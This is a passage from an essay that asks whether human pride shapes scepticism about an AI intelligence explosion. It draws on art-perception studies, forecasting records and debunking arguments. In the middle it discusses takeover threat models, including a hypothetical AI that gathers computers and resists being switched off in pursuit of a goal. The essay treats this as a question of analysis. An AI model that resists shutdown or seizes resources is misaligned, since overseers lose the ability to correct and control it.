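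But a preference for human work isn't necessarily a mistake. Parents treasure their own child's drawing without thinking it better than a Rembrandt, and a reader may reasonably care whether a love poem came from someone who had been in love. The lower ratings are mistaken when they measure something the maker's identity can't change, such as how colourful a picture is.

People also make assumptions about authorship when nobody gives them a label. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell 26 AI-made pictures from 24 made by humans. The median score was 60%, not much better than guessing. But people called their favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else said this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The gap was about the same whether a human or an AI had made the picture. Even among people who most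 disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite.

One possible reason is that people take their enjoyment of a picture as evidence that a human made it. If so, they would credit much of AI's best work to humans and could keep underestimating AI however good it became. Chen and colleagues can't rule out the reverse, that people preferred pictures they already believed were made by humans. Either way, this is the best evidence in these studies that people could still believe in human superiority after seeing excellent AI work. But the evidence concerns paintings, and it doesn't show that an economist who measures the returns to research makes the same mistake.

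### What a motive can and cannot show

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It explains why people hold a belief in a way that doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. People are sometimes right for bad reasons, so a motive can't make their conclusion false, but it can change how much their opinion counts as evidence.

Suppose you think an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance of happening, and then learn that a well-known scientist doubts it. If the scientist would doubt it 90% of the time when none was coming and 30% of the time when one was, your estimate should fall to 25%. But if pride would raise that 30% to 80%, your estimate should fall only to 47%. The scientist's pride removes nearly all the value of the opinion as evidence, but it gives you no reason to raise your estimate above 50%.

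The calculation applies only when you rely on the scientist's judgement. If the scientist gives an argument that you can check, such as a measurement of how much harder chip research has become, their motive hardly matters. Turing suggested that people had unflattering reasons for doubting that machines could think, but he still answered their other objections one by one.

There is good evidence that something besides the facts shapes expert opinion about AI. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading AI conferences in 2015. The median respondent expected AI to do every task better than human workers by 2061, but Asian respondents expected this more than 30 years earlier than North Americans did. Both groups worked in the same field and could read the same papers, so background or culture probably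 explains much of the difference. That is a reason to put less weight on both groups' intuitions, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

### Arguments that would work for octopuses

Most of the sceptical arguments discussed so far don't seem to depend on human pride, because they would still work if octopuses had built the laboratories and the chip factories.

| Sceptical argument | What it assumes about people |
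|---|---|
| No machine can do everything a human mind does | Human minds escape limits that apply to every machine |
| Making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder | People are already close to the limit |
| AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion | People are close to the limit on these two tasks |
| Institutions adopt AI slowly | People keep their authority, though not by being more intelligent |
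| Research gets harder as it advances | Nothing |
| Experiments need chips, patients or factories | Nothing |
| Rivals will stay close behind the leading AI | Nothing |

The argument of Lucas and Penrose is the clearest example of human exceptionalism. They point out that for any given machine, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer, and that a person may be able to see the right answer. Turing had replied to this argument before either of them made it. He said that nobody had proved human minds are free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine on such a question has won a "petty triumph" over that machine alone, since other machines may be cleverer still.

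Chollet's ball and the predictions of Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify. They are flattering to humans, but they are backed by reasons. For example, if chance makes some error unavoidable, any good forecaster, human or AI, will eventually reach a limit. These claims are also testable, and the results have been mixed. AI has beaten elite debaters at persuasion by text, but not yet at persuading people to act against their own interests.

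The charge does not apply to some of the best-known sceptics. Hanson expects emulations to do nearly all the work, and Erdil expects full automation at some point. Both doubt that one system will suddenly leave everyone else behind, but neither expects people to remain the most capable workers.

The argument that institutions are slow is the most open to this charge. It assumes that people will go on making the final decisions, though not that they are more intelligent than AI. People have made the final decisions about every earlier technology, so it is easy to take for granted that they will continue to.

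### The same charge against proponents

Sceptics, in turn, accuse proponents of thinking too much of humans. Walsh points out that many proponents expect self-improvement to take off at around the human level. He sees no reason for a threshold there, because "human intelligence is itself nothing special".

Yampolskiy replies with the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a simple kind of computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following rules with unlimited time and paper. On this view, human-level intelligence is special because it is universal. But a home computer from the 1980s, with enough memory, is universal in the same sense, and it never improved itself. Everitt and colleagues cite a better reply from the physicist Max Tegmark. Bacteria evolve their bodies and their behaviour, and people can redesign their behaviour by learning, but an AI could redesign its hardware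 as well.

A simpler answer is that the human level matters because humans currently do the research. When AI can replace them, the number of researchers no longer depends on how many people companies can hire. If another species did the research, its level would matter for the same reason. AI will take over some research tasks long before others, which suggests that there won't be a single threshold. The model by Cunningham and colleagues includes the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research, but not the human level. Walsh's objection therefore works against Good's picture of one decisive machine, but not against newer versions of the argument.

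The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun instead accuse those who fear an AI takeover of projecting onto machines a desire for dominance that evolution gave to people. They think a machine could be extremely intelligent without wanting to be in charge of anything.

They are right that intelligence doesn't bring that desire with it, and many proponents agree. Everitt and colleagues summarise the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Proponents worry that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. An AI that only wanted to calculate more digits of pi would do better with more computers, and it couldn't continue if someone switched it off. So it could come into conflict with people without caring about status. This reply assumes that the AI plans towards a goal, and Drexler has argued that it doesn't have to. A collection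 of specialised tools could automate AI research without any of them having long-term plans. But people have strong reasons to build systems that plan, because such systems can do more work without supervision.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, criticised believers in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He thought the idea appeals to clever people partly because it makes cleverness the most powerful thing in the world. Turing had thought that intellectuals valued thinking so highly that they couldn't bear machines to be better at it. Cegłowski thought the same attitude made them exaggerate what a better thinker could do. If the same trait can explain both belief and disbelief, it can't be used to show which is correct.

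Still, he identifies a real weakness in some arguments for an AI takeover. Everitt and colleagues use Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They infer that when two agents with very different levels of intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will usually win. This is almost true by definition. But a system that excels at mathematics or programming may not be intelligent in this sense, since it might be poor at getting its way among people. Anyone who predicts an AI's power from its test scores has to show that the ability carries over.

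### Whose forecasts came true

Comparing forecasts is fairer than comparing motives, because forecasts can be checked against events. Those who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate about AI's abilities. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold by 2025, and it succeeded. One such miss could be bad luck, but top forecasters have underestimated AI repeatedly. By contrast, Williams finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the next five years of AI has "held up surprisingly well".

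One good scenario is easy to overrate, because people remember the predictions that succeeded. I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would exist by 2010. Proponents' dates have often been too early, while those of experts in the past decade seem to have been too late. Even Erdil, one of the more cautious people in the present debate, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, compared with 2061 for the researchers who had presented their work in 2015.

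These errors look more like overgeneralising from experience, as Turing's English children did, than like refusing to face an unwelcome possibility. Superforecasters are good at their work partly because they start from how often similar things have happened, and that habit fails when something new arrives. AI forecasting systems, which have no status to defend, also underestimated AI progress, though they may have learned the mistake from human writing. Several sceptics have also changed their minds as the machines improved. Chollet has brought forward his date for AGI, and Erdil now expects much more of AI in the next year or two than he did in 2025. But Chollet hasn't withdrawn his argument against an explosion, so someone who suspects wounded pride could still point to that.

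The record also provides little evidence about takeoff itself, because no forecast of an intelligence explosion has yet had a fair test. A forecaster who was right about the olympiad could still be wrong about what happens once AI does most AI research. Kokotajlo's forecast that AI will probably automate AI research fully in 2027 is one of the few that will soon get a fair test.

Williams describes a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism", which takes this record seriously. Its holders accept that AI is improving rapidly, and they don't call current systems fancy autocomplete or predict that progress is about to stop. Above all, they don't assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious mechanism that machines couldn't copy, so they avoid the assumption that Turing complained about.

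Sceptics also have a general reason for doubt that has nothing to do with human pride. Extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence. Hanson's history of growth allows a rough estimate of how strong that evidence must be. If the last 10,000 years contained two great jumps, farming and industry, the chance of another in any five-year period would be about 0.1%. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%. Raising 0.1% to 20% would take evidence that is about 250 times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't.

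That is a high bar, but rapid progress towards machines that can do research might clear it, since nothing like them existed in those 10,000 years. The starting figure also depends on which period we count. Computers did not exist for almost all of those years, and a farmer in 1700 who used the same method would have thought the Industrial Revolution very unlikely.

Williams finds many of the arguments for scepticism persuasive, but he thinks none that he knows of is decisive. Responsible sceptics therefore have to accept that proponents might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in societies' decisions about AI.
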